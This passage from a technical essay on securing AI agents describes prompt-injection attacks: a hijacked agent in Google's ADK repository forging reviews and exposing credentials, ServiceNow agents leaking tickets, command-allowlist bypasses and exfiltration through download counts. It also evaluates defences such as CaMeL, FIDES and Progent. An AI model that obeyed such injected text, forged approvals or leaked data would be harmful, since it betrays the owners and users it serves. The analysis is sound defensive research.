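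He doesn't report how often this worked. Some evidence comes from the real repository, where another researcher had already made the sorting agent post a marker phrase in reply to a pull request, and where the bot's collaborator status was publicly visible. But nobody has publicly shown the whole chain running on Google's own system.

The second agent could do more than its maintainers probably intended. They had connected it to a set of GitHub tools but hadn't restricted its built-in ones, so it could also run shell commands and use its access token directly. The token couldn't push code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss pull request reviews.

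Lisichkin used these powers to design an attack with two pull requests. The first contains malicious code, and the attacker waits until a maintainer has commented on it and asked a colleague for a review. The second contains the injection that hijacks the agent. The agent then edits the maintainer's comment on the first pull request so that it seems to ask for an automated review, posts a favorable review, and removes the request for a human one. The first pull request then appears to have a complete review record, although no review took place.

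That person still has to merge the change, because pull requests in the repository don't merge automatically. Google's reward panel said it paid nothing for the report for this reason, as Google doesn't reward attacks that depend on deceiving someone. Google credited Lisichkin on its list of honorable mentions and confirmed on July 9 that it had hardened the repository.

Google's severity assessment seems reasonable, but the maintainer is a weaker safeguard than Google implies. The attack forges the evidence a maintainer would use to decide, so the automated review and the human decision could both fail for the same reason, as when all three gates in the financial pipeline missed the same figures. A maintainer who reread the code without relying on the earlier review would be a much better check.

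The flaw has caused no known harm. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an incident because the harm was "not merely potential but demonstrated." The monitor labels that reasoning as AI-generated, and it is wrong on this point, because Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on his own copy. However, other people had attempted injection attacks across the repository, and he also sent Google a log of those attempts.

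### The same weakness in a new pair of workflows

Google's developers added two more agents to the repository on the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery. He reported the first flaw on Tuesday, June 2, and the second on Friday, June 5, so that was probably the weekend of May 30. Google hadn't heard about either flaw by then, so the developers probably weren't ignoring a warning.

One of the new agents analyzed issues and pull requests whenever an outsider opened or updated one, and posted its analysis as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request, but only when a trusted account requested it in a comment. An issue containing a prompt injection could get the analysis agent to post that comment, and the account check would again pass because adk-bot was a collaborator.

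More was at risk this time because the workflow that ran the fixing agent held adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account. A list of permitted commands was meant to confine the agent, but it also had gaps, and an attacker who got through them could have copied both credentials. This theft wouldn't require anyone to merge anything, so Google's reason for not rewarding the first report doesn't apply to it.

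It is uncertain how much damage the credentials would have allowed. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token could be used to change the main code directly. Google replied that any code goes through an internal import and a further review before it reaches the codebase. It also said the cloud key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub, though the key gave access to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running AI models.

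By July 2 the two workflows were gone from the repository, but Lisichkin noted that adk-bot's token still had broad permissions. Google reported the problem fixed on July 21. When Pillar published, the panel had not yet decided whether to reward this second report.

Both pairs of workflows failed because adk-bot had been made a collaborator, a decision that appears in neither pair. Any workflow that trusts collaborators also trusts adk-bot, even if its developer has never heard of the bot. Adding a check to each workflow would have meant finding them all and remembering to add one to every new workflow. Removing the bot's collaborator status would have protected them all at once, so whoever managed the accounts was best placed to prevent the flaw.

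### ServiceNow's agents and the claim to be first

Pillar presents its finding as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The abstract of a poster that Lisichkin presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference describes it more cautiously as "one of the first documented" paths of this kind toward a compromised software release.

An earlier candidate is an attack that the security company AppOmni described in November 2025. It targeted Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's widely used software for help desks and other office work. If one agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another suitable agent on the same team to help. Three default settings make this possible: the standard language models support it, agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically join one team, and other agents can discover every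 published agent.

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research at the time, tested this with two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorizes help-desk tickets. The other can read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and used it to hide an instruction in a ticket.

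When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second. The second agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

ServiceNow said the system works as intended (The Hacker News, 2025), and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that this was expected behavior and not a bug, and found it alarming for that reason. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents and promotes it in the same report. But the test doesn't depend on the product, and ServiceNow didn't dispute how its agents had behaved.

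Whether Pillar was first depends on what counts as a production case. If the attack has to run on a live system, neither case qualifies, because Costello set up the agents himself and Lisichkin's full attack ran on a copy. If a demonstration on a commercial product is enough, AppOmni came first by about nine months. Pillar's claim holds only if the researcher has to find the flaw in one organization's live setup but may test it elsewhere. Before Pillar's report, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also described a related attack in which a malicious agent slips extra instructions into an ongoing exchange with another agent. The poster's wording is the better supported of the two.

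### Why the last sender is not enough

The ServiceNow case also shows that checking who started the chain of events, and not just who sent the last message, would not fully fix the ADK flaw. Now Assist already does something similar. By default, its agents run with the privileges of the user who began the interaction, however many agents are involved. In Costello's test, that user was the administrator, so the agents ran with the administrator's privileges.

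| Question | ADK repository | Now Assist test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sent the request last? | The sorting agent, as adk-bot | The ticket agent |
| Who started the run? | The stranger who opened the pull request | The administrator |
| Whose text shaped the request? | The same stranger | The ordinary user who wrote the ticket |
| Whose authority did the system rely on? | The last sender's | That of the person who started the run |

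A check on who started the run would have stopped the attack in the ADK repository, but it did not stop the one in Now Assist, where one person started the run and another wrote the text that shaped the request. The check would also fail if the ADK team had its agent sort the day's pull requests in a nightly batch, because no stranger would have started that run.

A privileged consumer therefore needs the origin of each request, meaning everyone whose text may have shaped it. A strict rule would allow the request only if each of those people was allowed to make it directly. The stranger wasn't allowed to start Google's second agent, and the ordinary user wasn't allowed to read the confidential ticket, so this rule would have refused both requests.

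The consumer still needs the identity of the last sender, because a record of origin is only as reliable as the stage that supplies it. If any account could attach a note saying that a maintainer had made the request, attackers would attach one. The model can't be trusted to write the record either, because an injected instruction that can make an agent post a comment can also make it name a false source. The software around the model can record the origin reliably, because it fetched the pull request and has the name of the account that opened it.

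The strict rule would also block some legitimate work. For example, an administrator may have a good reason to let an agent read a customer's ticket and then look up a record that the customer can't see. A system can make fewer such mistakes by tracking the origin of each value separately, as a design called CaMeL does, or it can send the blocked requests to a person.

### Separate identities

The simplest way to supply the origin is to give each agent its own account, with no more standing than the people whose text it reads. If adk-bot had been an outsider's account with permission to add labels, the existing check would have rejected its comment without any code changes. The account name would then have been a fair substitute for the origin, because anyone could have written the contributions this agent read.

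Lisichkin recommends narrow identities of this kind and advises against tying agents to user accounts or long-lived tokens. He also notes that the temporary tokens in the Gemini workflows were too weak to trigger other workflows, so a sorting agent that posted with one would probably not have triggered any.

An agent that works for both insiders and outsiders can't rely on its account name in this way. Suppose the online shop has one agent that answers customers' emails and handles requests from staff. A second agent grants exceptions to the refund rules when the first one requests them. Every request for an exception comes from the same account, whether a manager or a customer prompted it. The shop could run two copies of the first agent under different accounts and let only the staff copy request exceptions. That works as long as the staff copy never reads customers' emails, which is hard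 to guarantee when managers forward them.

ServiceNow's customers can apply the same idea to teams. AppOmni advises putting agents on separate teams, each with only the agents one task requires, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. A hijacked agent could still misuse its own team's capabilities.

Google has since published a stronger form of agent identity. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a refund agent with its own cryptographic key. The agent's software signs each change it proposes to the database, which verifies the signature before accepting the change. If someone later alters a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alarm.

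The signature proves which agent made a change, but not who prompted it. If a customer's message persuades the agent to pay $10,000, the software still signs the request, and the signature is valid. Saboo and Dong handle this case with a separate gateway that applies fixed rules. In their demonstration, the refund rule only checks whether the database command contains the text "149.00", so a real shop would have to replace it with one that compares the refund with the order.

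### Approvals that an agent cannot produce

The other approach is to ask a person before the privileged action. In the ADK repository, the second agent ran only when a maintainer wrote a comment. This didn't ensure that a person had approved the action, because another agent could comment from an account that counted as a maintainer's. Lisichkin advises against letting any agent start a more privileged one without a control that a prompt injection can't forge. A button that works only after a person logs in would meet this condition, as long as no agent holds that person's credentials.

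The approval also has to apply to one particular action. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* records a separate flaw in the ADK library itself. The library lets developers require confirmation before an agent uses certain tools, but an attacker who could insert events into the agent's session history could forge that confirmation and run a tool without permission. The library didn't check that the tool belonged to that agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed details matched the original request. Without the last check, a real approval for a $38.50 refund could be used for a larger one.

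Now Assist has a supervised mode in which the user reviews each action before it happens. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email, and says its attacks worked only when tools ran without supervision. How well this mode protects a company depends on what the reviewer sees. An administrator who has just asked for a ticket to be categorized may well approve a request to update it. If the screen also showed that the update came from an instruction in the ticket, and that the instruction's author cannot access the data being copied, the administrator would have a reason to refuse.

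## The command allowlist in Google's ADK repository

The two agents that Google's developers added that weekend ran from one script. The script accepted a shell command only if its first word was "git", the program that tracks changes to code, or "gh", GitHub's command-line program. This rule was an allowlist applied by the consumer, here the tool that runs the commands.

An allowlist in this position doesn't rely on trust in earlier stages. The tool accepts or rejects a command in the same way whether the model misread an issue, followed an injected instruction or had good reasons. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of such filters, puts the trust boundary in the same place. It treats the model, the software around the model and everything the model has read as untrusted, because an attacker may have written any command that reaches the filter.

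Putting the list in the model's prompt is much weaker than enforcing it in code. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested models whose prompts listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, and the models did not reliably comply. A separate program that hid the other tools and checked every call reduced unauthorized calls to 0%. This result follows from the design, since the program refuses such calls whichever model makes them. The program does not help when one agent passes work to another with broader permissions, which was the flaw in the ADK repository's account check.

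### Listing what to forbid

A denylist instead names forbidden commands and permits everything else, so a harmful command left off the list runs and nobody notices. Omissions from an allowlist are easier to catch, because the agent fails when it needs a missing command and somebody can then add it.

Chen and Lin measured how much denylists miss. They collected 1,709 of them from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, three agents that run shell commands. For seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying, a model suggested other commands with the same effects as the forbidden ones, and the researchers ran each suggestion in an isolated environment to confirm that it worked. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked it in some form left another way to do it. Blocking every way to read a file on their Linux test system would have taken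 another 217 entries on average.

These percentages are based on the assumption that anyone who forbids one way of deleting a file wants to prevent all deletion. Some authors may only want to stop the command that a model usually picks when it deletes files by mistake, and a short denylist can do that. But the list is a poor defense against an attacker who can read it, and many projects publish theirs with their code.

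The study identifies two likely causes. People who write denylists don't know the obscure commands, and they leave versatile ones off because they need them for other work. Versatile programs such as Git also cause trouble on an allowlist.

### Three gaps in the ADK filter

The ADK filter first applied a denylist, rejecting any command that contained one of 14 characters a shell could use for purposes such as chaining commands or redirecting their output. It then split the command into words and checked the first word. Lisichkin found three weaknesses in this filter.

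Git can start other programs as part of its normal work. The filter checked the program's name and looked for forbidden characters, but it didn't check what the program would do, so a command could begin with "git," pass both checks, and still run an attacker's code.

The filter also applied only to the tool that ran commands. The agent had other tools for writing files, with no restrictions on what it wrote. An injected instruction could make the agent save code in a file and then run it with a permitted program.

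Finally, both permitted programs ran with adk-bot's powerful, long-lived token, so an attacker could try to change the project through commands that the filter was designed to accept. The permissions listed in the workflow file applied only to the temporary token that GitHub issues for each job, which this workflow didn't use.

adilburaksen (2026), a contributor to the repository, pointed out a similar gap in file reading in *fix(scripts): confine run_antigravity file tools to the workspace*. The agent could use its file viewer to open any file on the machine, including one with cloud credentials, and copy the contents into its public report without running a shell command.

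*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, applies the computer security principle of complete mediation to tools. Under this principle, which the survey takes from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sensitive actions need explicit authorization, checked at the point of use. The ADK filter did check at the point of use, but on only one of several routes to the same effect. A designer who wants to protect a token should list every way its value could leave the machine, such as a command, a file viewer or a public comment. Each route needs a check, or the agent must lose access to it.

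adilburaksen proposed confining the file tools to the project's folder, using a function that Google's library already provided. The repository's own agent reviewed this change to its own restrictions and recommended approval. The change would have protected credentials stored elsewhere from the file viewer, but Git could still have started other programs, including code the agent had saved inside the folder. By June 9, four days after Lisichkin's second report, the maintainers had removed the script, and they later said that it wasn't coming back.

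### Replacing commands with narrow operations

Suppose the maintainers had wanted to keep the agents. They could have removed the command tool and offered a few operations, each with typed arguments. This is one possible set:

| Operation | Arguments | What the gate decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an issue | Issue number | Whether the issue is in this repository |
| Read a file | Path | Whether the path leads to a file inside the project's folder |
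| Label an issue | Label | Whether the label is on a fixed list |
| Comment on an issue | Text | Whether this is the run's only comment and is short enough |
| Propose a fix | Changed files, title, description | Whether the change is small enough and avoids protected files |

The agent no longer writes commands, so it can't add an option that makes Git start another program. Ordinary code performs each operation and has to treat the arguments strictly as data. For labels and comments, the code also selects the issue that started the run as the target. File changes now reach the project only through a proposed fix. The job that performs the operations holds the token, and the agent runs elsewhere without it.

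Comments still have to come from an account without permission to start other agents. Searching their text for keywords that trigger workflows would be another denylist.

GitHub already offers a system of this kind, *Safe Outputs*, for agents that work on code. The agent has no write permission and records the operations it wants as structured data. A separate job checks these requests and carries out the permitted ones, with limits on how many it can carry out and which repositories they can affect. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) explains that software can inspect a declared operation before it runs, and that an attacker who takes over the agent gets only read access.

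The rules for code changes are stricter. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists default limits of 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes per proposal. The job rejects changes to lists of software dependencies, instruction files for agents and hidden configuration folders unless the project's owners allow them. It opens each proposal as a draft by default, and the agent can't override that setting. Proposals also don't start the project's automated tests by default, which is sensible because the tests would run code the agent had just written.

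GitHub still lets an agent that proposes code changes run several Git commands. A gap in that command list would matter much less than it did in the ADK repository, because the agent's environment contains no credentials for changing the project.

The narrow operations would prevent some useful work. Under the old filter, the ADK agents could use Git to search the project's history or compare versions, and gh to look up related discussion. With only the five operations in the table, they couldn't do any of this until somebody added more. A person would also have to make any fix that required a new dependency, because the gate protects the dependency files. The agents couldn't run the tests, but the old filter didn't permit the usual commands for that either.

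The log of the agent's review of adilburaksen's proposal gives some idea of the drawbacks. When one command was refused or failed, the agent switched to a tool that looks up a pull request by number, and then completed the review. But it also turned to gh for the code changes and the status of automatic checks, so the maintainers would have needed operations for those too. A single run can't show how often an agent would get stuck.

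### The lists people write

Most people who set up an agent write rules about shell commands rather than design operations for it, and these rules tend to be broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters. Interpreter rules permit almost anything, because an interpreter runs whatever Python or JavaScript code it receives.

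Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The wording better fits shares of all users, in which case broad rules account for 48 of the 49.5 points, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of its protection. If they are shares of the rule-writers, just under half did. Many users also avoided the prompts in other ways. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to support a new default, in which a classifier reviews actions and the broadest rules don't apply, so it had an interest in showing that hand-written rules work badly.

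One developer's experience suggests why the rules end up so broad. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes how the developer spent a week on more than 80 narrow patterns for Claude Code. Permission prompts still appeared, often for several harmless commands joined in one line, and the developer replaced the patterns with a broad allowance.

Narrow patterns are also hard to get right. Anthropic's documentation explains that a rule naming only Git allows every Git command, which is the mistake in the ADK filter. It recommends naming the subcommand as well. It calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile," because people and models can write the same request in many ways. For limits that must hold however a command is written, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts access to files and the network.

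Some products have failed to enforce even a well-written list. GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an April advisory with the maximum severity of 10.0, reports that Google's command-line agent ignored detailed command lists in the mode that approves actions automatically, so a rule permitting one harmless command permitted every command. Google fixed this but warned that some workflows might now fail silently because their lists had never applied. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a parsing flaw that let unlisted commands through. Its developers fixed the flaw, but their statement in HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes the allowlist as "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox. A team should find out whether its product's maker regards the list as a security control before relying on it as one.

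### Web addresses, recipients, amounts and rates

An allowlist can also be too broad when a consumer applies it to the values inside an action. Claude Code's web-fetching tool came with a list of approved sites, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models and data. According to a June vulnerability record, GitHub's *Claude Code* (2026), the tool approved every address on the site, including those of files an attacker had uploaded. An injected instruction could make Claude request the attacker's files in a pattern that encoded private data. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads, so the attacker could read the data from the download counts.

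The record classifies this as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs" and rates it as medium severity, with no known exploitation. Anthropic has fixed it. Whoever wrote the list approved a site because it was reputable, but strangers controlled much of its content. They also assumed that fetching a page was harmless, although the request itself could carry information out. An entry for a site like this should name the specific pages or accounts the agent needs. The restriction also has to cover every route to the site, since an agent that is allowed to run a download program in the shell can bypass the web tool's list.

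For payments, *ToolFence* (2026), a proposed guard for agents' tool calls, makes the same point about recipients. A rule that permits the tool for sending money still lets the model choose who receives it. ToolFence therefore fixes the exact value of each security-sensitive argument, and each approval can be used only once. A shop that makes regular payments to 12 suppliers could use a simpler rule that lists their accounts. A refund can go to any customer, so the permitted account has to come from the order, because a fixed list would either be useless or include every customer.

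A cap on the size of each payment does not limit the total. If the shop allows refunds up to $100, an attacker can ask for $100 fifty times. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, issues a permit for each tool with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. It issues new permits for each session, so if each email to the shop starts a session, someone who sends fifty emails gets fifty allowances. The payment service should therefore count refunds across all sessions, for each order and each day.

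### Permitted but wrong

An allowlist doesn't catch a permitted value that is wrong for the case. The issue-sorting agent of Apache CloudStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, uses GitHub's system with tight settings. It can post only one comment per run and add labels only from a list of seven, including "bug," "question" and "documentation." If it labels a serious bug as a question, the gate accepts the label. The specification for GitHub's system acknowledges a remaining risk that the agent may write something that looks legitimate and stays within every limit but is inappropriate in context.

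Refunds have the same problem even if the payment service caps each one at what the customer paid. The cap blocks an $83.50 refund caused by swapping the digits of $38.50, but a customer owed $10 for a scratched lid could still receive the full $38.50, because the order record doesn't show how badly the kettle was damaged.

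## CaMeL: checking a tool call by where its data came from

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, records where each value an agent uses came from and checks that source before each action. For example, a refund should go only to the account in the shop's order record, but an account number from a stranger's email looks the same as one from that record.

### Planning before reading

Most agents work in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, so an injected instruction in one result can influence everything that follows. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which breaks this loop by having one model plan the actions and another read the results.

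The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets which tools to call and in what order. To get something from a text, such as a name or a summary, the program calls the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps the results in variables that the planning model never reads.

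The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023. Type-directed privilege separation has a similar split between privileged and quarantined agents, but it keeps free text from passing between them. CaMeL can let any text pass because its planning model handles only the name of the variable that holds the text.

Injected text therefore can't add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt a value that a planned step uses, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out. For this reason the interpreter also labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call. (CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities," but unlike Hardy's capabilities they describe a value and don't grant access to anything.)

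### Sending a budget to an address in the notes

Suppose a manager named Dana asks her assistant to send Bob the budget, and adds that his address is in Monday's meeting notes. The planning model can write the whole program from that request:

1. Read Monday's notes.
2. Have the reading model find Bob's address in them.
3. Open the budget.
4. Email the budget to that address.

The interpreter takes the permitted readers from each file's sharing settings, and a value extracted from a file inherits the file's label.

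| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | The notes file, which Bob and Priya can edit | Dana, Bob, Priya |
| Address | The notes file, through the reading model | Dana, Bob, Priya |
| Budget | The budget file | Dana, Bob |

An email policy might require that every recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. Bob is allowed to read the budget, so the interpreter sends it. If the email also quoted something that only Dana can read, the interpreter would refuse to send it to Bob, because only people allowed to read both parts can read the combined text.

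Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward Dana's inbox to an outsider named Eve. The reading model may well follow this instruction, but it has no email tool and the program has no step that forwards an inbox, so the worst it can do is return a wrong address.

A subtler injection gives Eve's address as Bob's new one. The reading model returns that address, with the same label as before, and the program continues to step 4. Eve isn't a permitted reader of the budget, so the policy blocks the call. It would also block a call with Priya's address, which a plain allowlist of colleagues would accept.

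The policy doesn't detect the injection. It would also block sending the budget to a real new address for Bob if the sharing settings didn't include that address, and it would allow sending the budget to Eve if the budget were public. A stricter policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. This would stop Eve in every case, but it would also block the honest version of Dana's request, because the notes are untrusted. One sample rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids messages to untrusted recipients in this way, and it would block the paper's own example plan, in which an agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel.

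### Results on AgentDojo

Most of this research uses the *AgentDojo* benchmark (2024). It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack), and injects an attacker's instructions into the data the agent reads. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. In the original tests, GPT-4o with no defenses completed 69.0% of the tasks when it wasn't attacked, and 47.7% of the attacks on it succeeded.

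Debenedetti and colleagues recorded two successful injections in their own evaluation of CaMeL. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain both in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

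Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with and without its policy checks. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks. The attack columns include only runs that finished.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
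| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the checks off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded. The split between planning and reading probably prevented many of the others, although the models may also have ignored many of the injections on their own. The checks stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by about half. The size of that reduction is uncertain because there were so few tasks.

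Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could again choose the actions. The split therefore failed, and only the policy checks prevented the damage.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reran all four settings and found a similar pattern. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Because the comparison used a competitor's adaptation of CaMeL, it may understate CaMeL's performance. CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. Using GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task.

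Planning in advance reduces task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL, with no policies configured, and tested the teams on industrial maintenance tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

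GPT-5.5 with no defense resisted all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, but this is weak evidence that a model can do without a gate. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model they target, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who did adapt their attacks broke every frontier model evaluated.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

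Some requests don't contain enough information for a plan. If Dana asks her assistant to do everything on today's to-do list, the planning model can't choose the tools without knowing what is on the list. A CaMeL program can branch on the data it reads, but only into branches the planning model wrote beforehand. Committing to a plan too early caused most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined.

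Microsoft's FIDES relaxes this restriction. It keeps the agent's usual loop, in which the planning model chooses one action at a time (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). When a tool returns data, FIDES hides only the parts whose labels are more restrictive than those of the material already in the model's context. The planning model might receive an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

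The model can then pass the variable to another tool, have a reading model extract something from it, or inspect the contents directly. Direct inspection makes the whole context untrusted, and from then on the policy blocks any action that requires a trusted context.

Costa and colleagues also describe a more limited kind of inspection. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. The reading model answers only yes or no, and the planning model reads that answer. A policy may accept the answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because a yes or no can't carry an instruction, though it can be wrong. Type-directed privilege separation lets such values through for the same reason. The evaluation didn't test this option.

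The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack, and the percentage of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
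| Tasks that depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Against the unprotected agent, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its checks on, none did, after Costa and colleagues excluded a few that the benchmark had misjudged or that their policies deliberately allowed. With FIDES running but its checks off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from inspecting hostile text and then acting on it.

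Some of the lost tasks are ones the policy is supposed to block, such as reading a bill from an untrusted file and paying it. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or read data it didn't need. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss in these 2025 results came from the model rather than the design.

The difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since almost every step depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES by letting the planning model read yes-or-no answers about the screen. Enough of those answers would reveal everything on the screen, so the design also limits the number of steps.

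### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL needs a written policy for each tool. A model could write one from a description in ordinary language, but its translation may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of safety rules for agents, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeL's policies are Python functions, so these figures are only indirect evidence.

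Most tools may not need their own policy, however. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that two general rules are enough in most practical cases. One allows an action with real consequences only if the agent chose it in a trusted context. The other allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it. The labels then record the details that would otherwise need separate rules.

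*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about values instead of origins. A model writes a small allowlist for each task, and ordinary code checks every tool call against it. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent Slack messages, so the model proposes adding the tools for this. A solver (software that settles logical questions) then compares the old and new allowlists. Progent applies the new one automatically if it only removes permissions, but requires approval if it permits anything extra.

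An injected request to email the inbox to Eve would add a permission, so it can't take effect unnoticed. On AgentDojo, Progent lowered the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and 6% of the proposed updates needed approval. In *SecureClaw*'s tests, Progent completed 59 of 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but let at least 20 of 629 attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Progent when people wrote the rules, so the result seems to depend on how a team sets it up.

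Progent's guarantee covers the list of permitted calls but not the reasons for them. Once a person has approved messages to any Slack user, a poisoned lookup could narrow the list to the attacker's account, and Progent would classify that change as safe. A rule that checks where data came from could reject an account taken from an untrusted page.

Rules about values can also block legitimate tasks. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict allowlist of payees stopped a legitimate payment to a new recipient, and the share of completed banking tasks fell from 100% to 80%. A rule that accepts any payee the user names would have allowed this payment if the user's request named the recipient.

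All these designs can send refused calls to a person, but people who have to approve too many stop paying attention. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent needs. Compared with asking before every consequential action, labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Their planner, Prudentia, which receives the labels and policies and tries to avoid conflicts, reduced approvals by a further factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. They tested without attacks and assumed that the person always agreed, so these figures measure how often people are interrupted, not whether they catch bad requests.

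Prudentia needs fewer user approvals partly because it asks about data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten tool calls. This is convenient, but more depends on that one decision. A user who approves an email containing an instruction in invisible text has also approved that instruction.

*CaMeLoT* moves some refusals earlier by translating a CaMeL program into a model of all the paths it might take and checking them before any tool runs. If company policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the program has no approval step, the checker returns the offending path and the planning model can repair the program. Rules that depend on actual values or readers still have to be checked at the tool call.

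### Wrong values with acceptable labels

A label records where a value came from but not whether it is correct. If a shop employee types 83.50 into the order record instead of 38.50, the amount has a trusted source and passes any rule about origin. A reading model can also miscopy an address from accurate notes, and a check on permitted readers would catch that mistake only by chance.

Keeping data away from the planning model can even hide such errors. In some runs by Peters-Gill and colleagues, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The requesting agent carried on because its program was written before the answer arrived and had no step to check the answer against the request. An ordinary agent could have noticed the mismatch.

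The user can also authorize the wrong source. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on a programming language whose label tracking they proved correct. The attacker still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file, Randori had marked the file's contents as acceptable, and the attacker had replaced those contents. When Randori couldn't mark data as acceptable in this way, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind.

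### Labels across handoffs

Unlike an allowlist at the consumer, a rule about the origin of data relies on an earlier stage to label the data and on every stage in between to preserve the labels.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent received the result as untrusted data, had its reading model summarize it, and inserted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messaging. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

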